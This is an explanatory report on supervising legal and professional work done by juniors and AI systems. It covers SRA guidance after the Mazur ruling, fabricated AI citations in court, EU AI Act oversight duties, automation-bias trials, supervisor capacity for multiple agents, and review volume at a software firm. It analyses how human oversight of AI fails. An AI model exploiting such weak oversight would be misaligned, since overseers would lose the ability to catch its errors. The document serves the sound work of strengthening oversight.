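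For about three weeks, lawyers also disagreed about whether poor supervision could be a crime. The Law Society published guidance suggesting that it could, and asked the court to confirm this. The court disagreed and amended its judgment in April, according to Legal Futures' *CA clarifies Mazur ruling after Law Society application*. Iain Miller, who had represented CILEX, thought the Law Society's reading would have encouraged opponents to start side disputes over whether a paralegal was "adequately" supervised. Someone who actually runs a case, instead of acting for a solicitor, can still commit the offence. But poor supervision by a solicitor who is in charge is mainly a matter for the SRA, so the wording of its guidance is very important.

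The Mazur appeal was about delegating tasks to people, and nobody asked the court whether a solicitor could delegate the same tasks to an AI system. A commentator in the Law Gazette used the case to warn that lawyers could become like a fuse, which absorbs the failure but doesn't direct the current. This is a fair worry if firms ask solicitors to sign off more AI output than they can read. A solicitor can refuse to sign something she had no chance to check, but her firm has to give her the authority to refuse and the time to check.

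### What the SRA changed in June 2026

The SRA published its new supervision guidance on 12 June 2026, according to Solicitor News. Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling* reports that the guidance grew from nine pages to 24. It creates no new rules, but the SRA considers it when deciding whether a firm has broken existing ones.

Both versions ask firms to set the amount of supervision according to eight risk factors. One is how badly a client could suffer, since a mistake that leads to prison or deportation is hard to put right. Three more are any legal limits on who may do the work, how much judgement it needs, and whether the client is vulnerable. The other four are the experience and workload of the person doing the work, how busy the supervisor is, whether the two work in the same place, and what other help is available.

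The SRA doesn't say how to weigh these factors against each other. A firm might have a paralegal with 15 years' experience who prepares deportation appeals and a new one who chases small debts. A mistake by the first could do far more harm, but the second is more likely to make one. Two sensible partners using the same list could disagree about which paralegal needs more of the supervisor's time.

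The rest of the wording changed more, as a comparison with the SRA's previous text shows:

| Subject | Before | From June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Litigation by unauthorised staff | They may only support a solicitor, and must work for the same firm | They may perform any task for a solicitor who keeps responsibility and control |
| Oversight of current work | "while it is live, at all key stages" | "including at key stages where appropriate" |
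| Complex cases | The supervisor should see the whole course of the matter | She should see enough of it to oversee it effectively |
| Limits on delegation | Firms suggest being clear about who is responsible for each task | Delegation must be clear, and staff must not go beyond it |
| Written reasons | Firms should be able to show why they chose their arrangements | The same, and solicitors should record their own reasoning |
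| AI | Not mentioned | Two short paragraphs |
| Fictional cases | Two case studies and two brief examples | Six case studies |

The SRA no longer expects a supervisor to see as much of the work, but it is stricter about what she writes down. This makes sense for large numbers of similar claims, where a solicitor can probably prevent more errors by designing a good process than by looking at every case at every stage. But when something went wrong, the old wording made it easier to judge whether the supervisor had followed it. If she had skipped a key stage, she plainly hadn't, whereas now she can argue that looking at that stage wasn't appropriate.

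The looser wording also covers all legal work, although the court ruled only on litigation. Jonathan Peddie, an SRA director, told Legal Futures that the regulator's overall position "remains the same" and that firms should still base their supervision on risk. The general approach has not changed, but a firm that wrote its procedures around "all key stages" can now do less.

### The six case studies

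The SRA's six fictional case studies are the closest it has to worked examples. Two end in fines, two describe arrangements the SRA considers ineffective, and two show how a firm could make delegation work.

The first is the conveyancing firm that paid a £15,000 fine over its outdated lease template. The firm had introduced the template to save time. This was reasonable for leases from a single developer, but nobody was responsible for noticing when the developer's terms changed.

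The second firm pursued consumer claims and paid £30,000. Its 12 paralegals followed a process map, a chart of the steps to take with each new claim. Some took account of what defendants told them or asked their supervisor for advice, while others sent the next standard letter regardless. The supervisor worked three days a week, had other duties, and had practised only criminal litigation since qualifying. He could see a list of the files but discussed the work only when someone asked him a question.

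That firm then hired three full-time lawyers to supervise the team and retrained the paralegals on when to escalate. Every month, the new supervisors had to check some of each paralegal's live files, picked at random. The SRA doesn't say how many, although the number greatly affects their chance of finding faults. Suppose they read three files from each of the 12 paralegals, and 5% of each paralegal's files are faulty. By the sampling formula in the previous section, they have an 84% chance of finding at least one faulty file across the team, but only a 14% chance of finding one from any given paralegal. Three files would still probably expose a paralegal who ignored every reply from a defendant.

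The most detailed positive example is Firm A, the road accident practice from the first section, where the solicitor supervises the legal executives, who manage the paralegals. The solicitor drafts and controls every template and process, and sets clear rules about who does which tasks. The legal executives check that people follow the rules and report exceptions to her. She meets the executives every week, and how often she meets the paralegals depends on their competence.

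She also monitors figures such as caseloads, complaints and audit scores. The firm adjusts its audits when the team's membership, experience or workload changes, even though the work stays low-risk, because a process that worked with five experienced paralegals may fail when three of them leave.

Firm A could discover a problem like the outdated lease template if a legal executive reported an exception, complaints rose, or an audit found the mistake. But the audit would find it only if the auditor compared each letter with the lease. An auditor who compared the letters with the template would pass all of them, even though the advice was wrong.

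In one of the other three cases, which are shorter, a solicitor supervises a far more experienced colleague. The SRA thinks she can manage this with clear roles and suitable controls. In another, Firm K's junior staff do a large volume of high-risk work, and their supervisors check only a small sample because they don't have time for more. The SRA doesn't accept that excuse and tells the firm to pay for enough supervision. At Firm H, a solicitor with her own clients reviews ten paralegals' work every few months, which the SRA also considers ineffective.

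These cases make the extremes clear, but most firms are somewhere in between. Firm A differs from Firm H in almost every way, so a reader can't tell which differences matter most. Would Firm H's arrangement be acceptable if the solicitor looked every month, or had five paralegals? The SRA could answer by changing one fact at a time until its verdict reversed, as in the two versions of Priya's invoice.

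### Should the SRA set a number?

Apart from the case studies, the guidance contains few figures. At least one person supervising a firm's regulated work must have practised as a lawyer for three years or more. The guidance sets no maximum number of people per supervisor, minimum sample of files or acceptable error rate. A firm can follow every suggestion without finding out how many serious errors its supervisors miss.

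The SRA deliberately sets the standards firms must meet without prescribing how to meet them. The main argument for this is that firms differ so much. A limit of six paralegals per supervisor could be too strict for simple debt claims and much too loose for asylum appeals. Firms might also treat a minimum as a target. If the SRA required supervisors to read 5% of files, a firm that now reads 15% could cut back and still comply. A fixed rule would also go out of date as firms changed how they work, which is happening quickly with AI.

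But under this policy, a small firm that wants to comply can't easily know whether it has done enough until something goes wrong, when the missing check will look obvious in hindsight. A large firm can pay a specialist to advise on what the SRA is likely to accept. The lack of figures also makes it hard to compare firms or tell whether supervision is improving.

The SRA could publish worked calculations without turning them into rules. For example, it could show how many files Firm A's solicitor would need to read to have a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects one file in 20, and explain why Firm K would need to read more. Firms could choose another number if they explained why. They would still have to decide how many errors are acceptable, as they already do whenever they pick a sample size, often without realising it.

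The SRA's practical tips would also benefit from better evidence. Many are "good practice suggestions we have heard from firms", such as a daily call with staff who work remotely. The SRA doesn't cite any trial of these suggestions, though they sound sensible. The firms that offered them may supervise better than most for other reasons.

The largest gap is in the coverage of AI. The SRA tells firms to consider what effective supervision of AI-assisted work looks like, to make sure people review the output appropriately, and to keep an authorised individual responsible. It doesn't say what an appropriate review would include, and none of the six case studies has an AI system doing the work. Some of the general advice also assumes a human junior, such as the advice that supervision should always include direct discussion between the supervisor and the person she supervises. A solicitor can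 ask a chatbot why it drafted a letter as it did, but its answer isn't reliable evidence of how it produced the letter.

### The August 2026 warning notice

Two months later, the SRA published a warning notice about AI. It had received 42 reports of possible misuse between July 2025 and July 2026. According to the Law Gazette, it was investigating inaccurate citations, supervision and breaches of confidentiality. The count includes only what somebody noticed and reported, so although it is tiny for a profession with more than 150,000 practising solicitors, it is very weak evidence of how often they misuse AI.

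In one of the best-known cases, the law firm Pinsent Masons cited an insolvency rule that didn't exist after a junior lawyer relied on research that an AI tool had made up, according to Legal Cheek's *SRA warns over AI misuse following rise in blunders* (2026). The firm reported itself to the SRA over misleading letters to the court, according to Global Legal Post's *SRA issues AI hallucination warning after 42 reports of potential misuse*. A supervisor in this position is checking both the junior's work and the AI tool's, and may not know that AI was used.

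The SRA's *Misuse of AI* (2026) warns that supervisors may be in breach if a junior's false citations reach a court without adequate review. Solicitors should be sure that every case they cite is genuine and relevant, has a citation that others can verify, and supports the argument. A firm could easily turn this into a do-confirm checklist to use just before filing. Checking that a case supports the argument needs the most care, because an AI tool can cite a real case but misdescribe what the judge decided. Searching a database for the case name would catch an invented case but not this error.

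The SRA relies heavily on the Ayinde judgment of June 2025, in which the High Court dealt with two cases of false citations together. In the first, a claim against Haringey council, a pupil (trainee) barrister cited five cases that didn't exist. In the second, 18 of the 45 authorities cited were fictitious. The client had done the research using AI, and his solicitor relied on it without checking, although clients normally rely on their solicitors for legal research.

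The court referred the lawyers to their regulators. It also said that a referral is likely to be appropriate whenever a lawyer puts false citations before a court, whether or not AI produced them. In the pupil's case, the court raised questions about how her chambers had supervised her and whether she was competent to do the work they gave her.

The judges added that guidance alone wasn't enough, and that the profession's leaders needed to take practical steps to make sure lawyers followed it. Several professional bodies had already warned about invented cases. Another warning notice could easily have as little effect, although this one reminds solicitors that they risk disciplinary action if they ignore it.

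Confidentiality is harder to supervise than citations. The SRA warns that a solicitor who enters client information into a public AI tool will probably breach confidentiality, and may permanently lose the client's right to keep legal communications private. A supervisor can find an invented case by checking the finished document, but she can't tell from it what her junior pasted into a chatbot. The firm has to prevent such breaches beforehand, by choosing suitable tools and telling staff what they may enter.

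In *SRA supervision and AI* (2026), an October guest article for Legal Futures, Eleonora Dimitrova predicts that the SRA will care more about such early decisions than about whether somebody checked a particular output. She expects it to ask why a firm chose a system, what risks it identified, and what it understood about where the data would go. Her prediction is plausible and consistent with the SRA's new emphasis on written reasons. But she goes too far when she dismisses output checking as "reactive". The SRA and the courts both insist that lawyers check their citations, and careful procurement records wouldn't have stopped any of the false citations from reaching a judge.

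### What other bodies supply

The Bar Standards Board (BSB), which regulates barristers in England and Wales, has also published guidance on AI. According to Legal Cheek, the BSB warns that free AI tools are generally unsuitable for legal work. This is more specific than much of the SRA's advice, and a supervisor can apply it immediately. But price is only a rough guide to a tool's safety, and the SRA points out that paid tools can also lack adequate safeguards.

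The BSB's guidance is 14 pages long. The barrister Gordon Exall summarised it on his blog and added seven checklists, and he wrote others to go with the SRA's passage on AI. Exall (2026) lists both posts. Because he is a practising barrister, his checklists suggest that lawyers want something they can use while checking. But seven is a lot for one subject, and without a trial nobody knows which items prevent errors. A chambers could start with the few items that apply just before a document goes to court.

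Legal aid contracts are more prescriptive because the government pays for the work and can set conditions. The Standard Civil Contract requires face-to-face supervision at least once a month, supervisors with relevant experience, and temporary cover when a supervisor is away. The SRA recommends some of these requirements to other firms as examples of good practice. A monthly meeting is easy to verify, but a supervisor can hold one without opening any files. The rule about cover may be more valuable, because without it an otherwise good system can stop whenever the supervisor is away.

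The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) has a code of ethics that follows the international code for accountants. It requires members to decide whether a technology is suitable for their purpose before they rely on its output. They should consider, for example, whether anyone has tested the technology for that use and whether they, or an expert they can ask, understand it well enough to explain it. These questions help members decide whether to use a tool, but not how many of its outputs to read.

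In June 2025 the FRC published guidance for auditors that works through the introduction of a hypothetical AI tool on an audit and explains what to document. The SRA's guidance has no similar example. The FRC also reviewed how the six largest audit firms approve and monitor such tools. It found that the firms had procedures for approving a tool before staff used it, but didn't formally measure the tools' effect on audit quality.

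A firm can also use parts of IOSCO's toolkit, although it is intended for examiners. For example, if an examiner would ask what happens when nobody responds to an alert, the supervisor could find out before the examination.

UK health and care regulators issued a joint statement in September 2026. A shared position makes sense in a hospital, where professionals with different regulators often look after the same patient. Without one, a nurse and a doctor would have to reconcile two sets of instructions before agreeing on who checks what.

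### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Most of these texts put the duty on the professional who uses an AI system, but the European Union's AI Act also puts a duty on the company that develops it. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight required depends on the risks, the setting and the system's autonomy.

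Where appropriate, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, watch for faults and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to ignore or reverse an output and stop the system safely. The Act names automation bias and expects the provider to help overseers stay aware of it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

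These requirements mostly cover what people must be able to do, and don't set a standard for how well they do it. Suppose a bank uses an AI system to assess loan applications. The provider supplies clear explanations, a warning about automation bias and an easy way to override each decision, but a bank employee approves every recommendation after four seconds. The provider may have done everything Article 14 requires, and the bank would still have almost no effective oversight. The Act doesn't set a minimum time per decision or a share of errors the employee must catch.

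Article 14's only numerical requirement applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police, border and asylum work. Separate confirmation is important because the second person adds much less protection if she can see that the first has already agreed. A law firm could use the same rule for a few decisions that it can't reverse.

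Most AI tools in a professional office fall outside Article 14, because the Act treats only certain uses as high-risk. These uses include recruitment, credit scoring and helping judges to research and interpret the law. An AI research tool used by a solicitor wouldn't normally count. But the list also includes systems that monitor and evaluate people at work, so a firm in the EU could face stricter rules for an AI system that grades its paralegals than for one that drafts their letters.

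None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The main ones were due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards detailing them weren't ready. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the change took effect on 27 July. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. A firm buying a system before then can still ask the vendor to demonstrate how a supervisor would reverse a wrong output and how long she would take to notice one.

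## What changes when the work is done by an AI system?

People often suggest supervising an AI system as if it were a bright junior who works quickly and sometimes makes mistakes. The comparison helps a supervisor decide who answers for the work and how much of it to check. It helps less with finding mistakes, because an AI system tends to go wrong in different ways from a person and gives fewer signs of it. It is also little help in deciding how many systems one person can supervise.

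### What carries over

The supervisor stays responsible whether a person or an AI system does the work. In Mertz, an Australian family law case, a paralegal used AI to put a list of references in alphabetical order, then copied some of them into the footnotes. Invented material reached the court, which ordered the solicitor to pay $10,000 towards the other side's costs, according to LSJ, an Australian journal for solicitors. Two barristers had also worked on the documents without noticing the invented material.

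Mertz also shows why the amount of checking should depend on the harm a mistake could do, not on how dull the task is. A false reference can mislead a court even if it comes from a task as simple as alphabetising. In Legal Futures' *AI in law firms* (2026), a guest article from November, Rafael Patron of the Italian Association of Artificial Intelligence Professionals suggests sorting AI-assisted work by the consequences of an error. A supervisor can read a routine covering letter as she would read a junior's draft, but she needs to check a research note more thoroughly if it decides whether a client goes to court.

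Clear limits also work for AI systems, and a firm can sometimes enforce them better than it can with people. A junior can forget her £400 spending limit, but a firm can set its payment system to block any larger payment an AI agent requests.

Escalation needs more care. A junior who sees something odd may mention it even if no rule requires it. An AI agent may also stop and ask, but a firm shouldn't count on it to do so in situations nobody has tested. It is safer to list the triggers for escalation, such as a missing document or a changed bank account, and to check some of the cases the agent did not escalate.

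### Six genuine cases and a wrong answer

Patron gives an example in which a trainee hands a partner a research note that an AI tool helped to draft. The note is about limitation, the legal deadline for starting a claim, and cites six authorities, all real and correctly cited. The partner checks the citations, finds the conclusion convincing and signs the note off without testing the reasoning.

Suppose the client's surveyor missed serious cracks in a house in March 2019, and the client found out in 2025. According to the note, the client had six years to sue for breach of contract, so the claim expired in March 2025. All six cases support that. But English law sometimes gives people who sue for negligence three years from when they learned of the damage, which the note doesn't mention. The note passed every citation check, but a client who relied on it could give up a good claim.

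The partner could test the note by listing the possible claims and important dates before reading its conclusion. She could then ask which single fact would reverse the answer and look for it in the file. This takes longer than looking up six cases, so she would do it only for notes that settle something important.

Patron thinks that a junior's note usually shows where its author was unsure, through a hedged sentence or a thin paragraph, while a note drafted with AI tends to read as finished. This seems right, though some juniors bluff. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that fluent writing makes reviewers less careful, but found no study that had tested this directly.

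Asking the system how confident it is may not help. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested several chatbots on Indian contract law. Meta AI gave a wrong answer with high confidence 31.7% of the time, compared with 15.0% for Perplexity and 6.7% for ChatGPT. Meta AI's average confidence was 9.1 out of 10. Newer versions may do better, but the differences between tools are large enough that a firm should test a tool's confidence scores before relying on them.

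Qualifications can also disappear after someone has written them down. A tax adviser might write a note whose conclusion depends on three assumptions, then use AI to summarise it, turn the summary into a letter and shorten the letter for the client's board. Mondaq warns that qualifications can drop out even if each step seems to work as intended. The board would then read a conditional answer as a definite one. A supervisor who sees both the original note and the final letter can catch this by comparing the assumptions in each.

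AI also makes human juniors harder to assess. LSJ points out that using AI can make someone look more capable by the usual signs, such as fluent writing and quick research. A supervisor who used to judge trainees by their prose needs another method, such as asking them to explain the note without looking at it.

### One mistake in every file

Ten paralegals tend to make different mistakes, but an AI system that misreads a clause once will probably misread it in every similar lease, because the same model and instructions produce all the letters. A firm can usually survive scattered errors in ten of 1,000 letters, but might not survive the same serious error in all of them.

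People can repeat errors too, as the conveyancing firm with the outdated template did for more than five years. An AI system makes repeated errors more likely in work that never used a template. But they can also be easier to correct, because a firm can change one instruction and test the result instead of retraining ten people, some of whom may forget.

Repeated errors also change how a supervisor should choose what to read. Suppose the system always misreads one kind of break clause, which appears in 2% of leases. If she reads 25 letters at random, she has about a 40% chance of seeing the error. If she reads one letter for each kind of clause, she is certain to see it. She still needs some random letters, because she can't list every kind of clause in advance.

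As with a checklist, a second check by another AI system adds little if it fails for the same reasons as the first.

### When the track record stops counting

A supervisor usually checks a junior's work less as the junior proves reliable. Hospitals do this formally when they raise a trainee's entrustment level. This works because the trainee is the same person next month, with a little more experience.

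An AI system can change overnight when its vendor updates the model. Suppose a supervisor has read 59 of the system's letters, chosen at random, without finding an error. After an update, those letters are evidence about the old version. The new version may well be better on average but worse at the particular task she uses it for.

She could keep a set of 50 old matters with known answers, including some that earlier versions got wrong, and test the system on them after every update. If the results are as good as before, she can return to light checking sooner. Otherwise, she should treat the system as new. Her firm also needs to know when updates happen, so it could ask the vendor to give notice or let it keep an older version for a while.

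Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, argues that the legal system has this problem on a larger scale. After more than 1,500 cases involving AI hallucinations, courts have told lawyers to review AI-assisted filings carefully. Williams concludes from the New York courts' rules and guidelines that the system substitutes process for evidence, and calls for shared measures of error and up-to-date benchmarks. Lawyers could use these to estimate how often a tool goes wrong on a given kind of task, which they can't learn from an instruction to be careful. A firm would still have to test the tool on its own files.

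### No career to lose

A paralegal who invents a case may lose her job and her chance of qualifying as a lawyer, so she has a reason to be careful. A firm can cancel its contract for an AI system, but that threat won't improve the system's current draft. The firm has to get the same protection from testing, technical limits and checks.

Sanctions have drawbacks for people as well. LSJ notes that the stigma around AI mistakes may lead new lawyers to hide their use of AI, so that their supervisors check the wrong things. A firm may learn more by asking juniors to record how they used AI, provided it doesn't punish them for being honest.

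The earlier warning that lawyers could become like fuses applies to anyone who oversees an AI system. Johann Laux of the Oxford Internet Institute discussed the same risk on a podcast in February 2026, using the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when the technology fails. Laux added that people trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is in the loop. That trust is misplaced if the human can't catch the system's errors.

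### A framework for overseeing AI

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for effective human oversight that covers both individual outputs and the system that produces them. It defines oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening when necessary to reduce its risks. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe, so appointing an overseer and giving her a manual doesn't by itself count as success.

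The framework separates the task from the oversight of it, then divides the oversight into at least three layers:

| Layer | What people do | In a law firm |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Correct or stop a single output before it does harm | A solicitor fixes a letter before it goes out |
| Systemic | Look for patterns across many outputs and change the system or the way people use it | Someone notices that every letter misreads the same clause |
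| Compliance | Enforce legal and contractual duties | The compliance officer suspends a tool that breaches confidentiality |

A firm used to supervising juniors is more likely to lack the systemic layer than any other. Without it, a solicitor could correct the same mistake in 30 letters and still find it in the next one.

Gaube and colleagues also describe three forms of oversight, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. Error detection requires her to notice that an output is wrong and decide whether to override it. Synergy requires her to override wrong outputs and accept right ones reliably enough that she and the system together do better than either would alone. A firm should decide which of these it needs, because someone who can finish a letter when the software crashes may still be poor at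 spotting mistakes in a letter that looks finished.

The framework is a proposal, and adopting it may not reduce firms' mistakes. It also defines success by outcomes, so where serious harm is rare, a supervisor would need a substitute measure, such as the share of deliberately planted errors she catches.

### How often do people accept wrong advice?

Automation bias makes error detection harder. Researchers measure it by giving people a mixture of correct and deliberately wrong advice, then comparing their decisions.

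*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an influential experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller randomised study of 20 doctors training in radiology. They read 15 invented case reports and decided what to do next, such as ordering a biopsy. Each report included an estimate of the cancer risk, which was wrong in about half the cases each doctor saw.

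| Who decided | Right decisions with correct advice | Right decisions with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Early-stage residents | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% |

Most worryingly, early-stage residents chose the right next step for malignant cases in 23 of 25 decisions (92%) when the estimate was correct, but in 12 of 25 (48%) when it was wrong.

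The two studies seem to conflict on whether experience protects people from wrong advice. Wrong advice barely affected the advanced residents, but it misled very experienced radiologists more often than not. The residents may have had an easier task, because they read descriptions of the findings, while the radiologists had to interpret images. The wrong estimates shown to the residents were also at least 33 percentage points from the correct ones, and the advanced residents' median confidence was 1 out of 5 for wrong estimates and 5 out of 5 for correct ones. Experience probably protects people when it makes an error obvious, but it is less clear that a senior partner would catch a subtle one.

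Doctors can also be misled by AI errors when they can choose whether to consult the AI. In a 2025 randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional help from ChatGPT. Half could see its real recommendations, and the other half could see recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted it. The group with the real recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the group with planted errors scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the unadjusted gap on the other three was about 23 points.

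All these participants had taken a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output, so the course wasn't enough to protect them. The trial can't show whether the course helped, because every group had taken it.

None of these comparisons included doctors working without AI, so part of each gap may come from good advice helping rather than bad advice doing harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* suggests that bad advice does cause harm. It reports that 223 healthcare professionals in a simulation were less accurate with wrong AI advice than they had been without any AI advice. These experiments also gave wrong advice far more often than a firm would tolerate from a real tool. Rarer errors would mislead people less often, but each might be harder to notice because of the low-prevalence effect.

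The same people might also have missed the errors if a junior had made them. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI system. Wrong advice reduced clinicians' accuracy whichever label it had. If this holds more widely, supervisors may be too ready to accept any confident answer, and the main difference with AI would then be how many such answers they receive.

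The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work. A firm could consider this when it buys software. If a solicitor can approve a letter with one click but has to fill in a form to reject it, the design encourages her to approve it.

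### Do checklists, pauses or training help?

Few trials of remedies have turned up, and none tests a checklist for reviewing AI output the way researchers have tested surgical checklists.

The most encouraging study, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested warnings on 72 physicians who had taken AI training. Each physician assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, and the advice for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a green, amber or red rating from three other AI models. Physicians who saw these warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

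The true benefit could therefore be very small or quite large, and the trial can't separate the effect of the lights from that of the general accuracy figure. A more basic problem is that the researchers planted the errors, which other AI models may have found easier to spot than the mistakes that AI models make naturally and may share. If all three models shared a misunderstanding, the physician would see a green light beside a wrong answer.

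Forced pauses, such as hiding the AI's answer until the user has committed to her own, have had mixed results. Researchers call them cognitive forcing functions, and *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" in medicine and aviation. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises evidence that, in one-off decisions, such pauses reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do. But it also cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing functions did not reduce the bias.

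The pauses that work best also tend to annoy people. A partner who has to write her own answer to every limitation question before seeing the AI's loses most of the time the tool was supposed to save. She could instead do this only for the notes that determine whether a client sues, and for a small random sample of the rest.

*AI Watchdog* reports that, across five studies with 731 participants, an AI system's explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task oneself. A link to the exact paragraph of a judgment should therefore be more useful than a page of reasoning, because a solicitor can check it in a minute.

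Some systems withhold the answers they are most likely to get wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) randomly assigned clinicians to see either all of an AI model's predictions or only some of them. Withholding predictions reduced the overall harm, but the clinicians missed more problems that were there. A firm that tries this should check whether its staff take a withheld answer to mean that nothing is wrong.

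General warnings don't seem to be enough. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research in which clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable. Direct experience of AI errors might work better. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* reports a survey of 380 Indian law students in which those who had come across fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had come across none. These ratings are self-reported, and careful students may simply find more fabrications. But a supervisor could easily test the idea by giving trainees a few AI notes with planted errors and seeing whether they check the next batch more carefully.

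Laux made a similar point about instructions. A firm can give an overseer two sheets of paper about bias and errors and tick a box to confirm that it has instructed her, but it has to test what she does with the instructions to learn whether they work. He acknowledged that this testing is slow and expensive, and a small firm couldn't do it for every policy. Such a firm could start with the few tools whose errors would do the most damage.

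### How many agents can one person supervise?

An AI agent can produce work faster than anyone can read it. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 exam answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to work out where the AI was weak and focus on those answers, or on borderline grades.

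Robotics researchers have a simple formula for the upper limit on the span of supervision. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich introduced the idea of **fan-out** in 2003 for people who control several robots:

fan-out = (unattended time + attention time) / attention time

Suppose an agent can work for 20 minutes before it needs its supervisor, who then spends five minutes on it. Each agent takes five minutes of her time in every 25, so she can supervise at most 25 / 5 = 5 agents.

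She can reach five only if the agents take turns perfectly and she never does anything else. In practice, two agents will often need her at once, and one will have to wait. In a standard queueing model that assumes the times vary widely around these averages, each of five agents waits about six minutes on average for its five minutes of attention, even though she has nothing to do for a fifth of the day. With three agents, the average wait is a little over two minutes.

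If the agents go ahead unless she objects, the delay is also dangerous, because anything in the queue that she hasn't read by the deadline takes effect anyway.

She also has to remember what each agent was doing. If that takes two minutes each time, her attention time rises from five minutes to seven and the limit falls to 27 / 7, which rounds down to three agents. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell studied simulated drones in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008). The number that one person could manage fell by up to 67% once they allowed for waiting, including delays when operators lost track of the situation.

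Simultaneous failures are worse. If all five agents use the same database and it goes down, they will all need her within a minute or so. The last will wait about 20 minutes, or longer if the first problem is difficult. A firm that plans for an average day will have too few supervisors when this happens.

The formula also gives a higher number of agents when the supervisor checks less carefully. If she cuts her attention time from five minutes to one, the number rises to 21. A firm should therefore first measure how long she needs to find most seeded errors, and use that as the attention time.

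### What driverless cars show

At driverless taxi companies, one person already supports many cars. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars per assistant. The ratio for cars on the road is lower, since some cars are always parked or charging.

When a car detects a possible problem, such as a blocked lane, it sends a question to one of these assistants, who answers while the car continues to drive itself. In the terms used earlier, the company relies on escalation rather than having assistants watch 43 screens. This works for problems the car detects, but an assistant can't help with a mistake that the car doesn't flag.

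In 2023, Cruise, a rival that has since closed, said that its cars received remote help 2–4% of the time. The fan-out formula would allow one person to support 25 to 50 cars at that rate, but Cruise had about one assistant for every 15 to 20. The spare capacity was presumably for busy periods.

In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked an assistant to confirm. The company said its cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for help at once that requests backed up, and some cars waited long enough to add to the traffic jams.

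An office can learn from the backlog but shouldn't copy the ratio, because a partner may need half an hour to test a limitation note, while an assistant may need only seconds to say whether a lane is blocked. A wrong note can also sit unnoticed in a file for years, unlike a stuck car, which is obvious to everyone behind it.

### What happened when developers doubled their output

The best evidence on volume in office work comes from a software company. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) analysed the work of 802 developers there between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double output, measured in pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code that a colleague would normally review before it takes effect.

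The average developer's monthly pull requests rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. AI probably didn't cause all of this increase. He et al. compared developers with their colleagues in the same months, and their main estimate was that AI had raised output by a factor of about 1.5. This estimate is also uncertain because the developers chose when to start using AI.

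The company's total output rose even more, to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing it grew by a factor of only 1.5. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as much to review:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

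If 68% of a total 3.1 times as large had human review, people were still reviewing well over twice as many changes as before. But changes that no person reviewed went from 11% of the old total to 32% of the new one, so their number rose roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled.

A careful reviewer may approve a good change without comment. But if reviewers had kept reading as closely as before, their comments would probably have increased along with the amount of work, unless the code had become much better.

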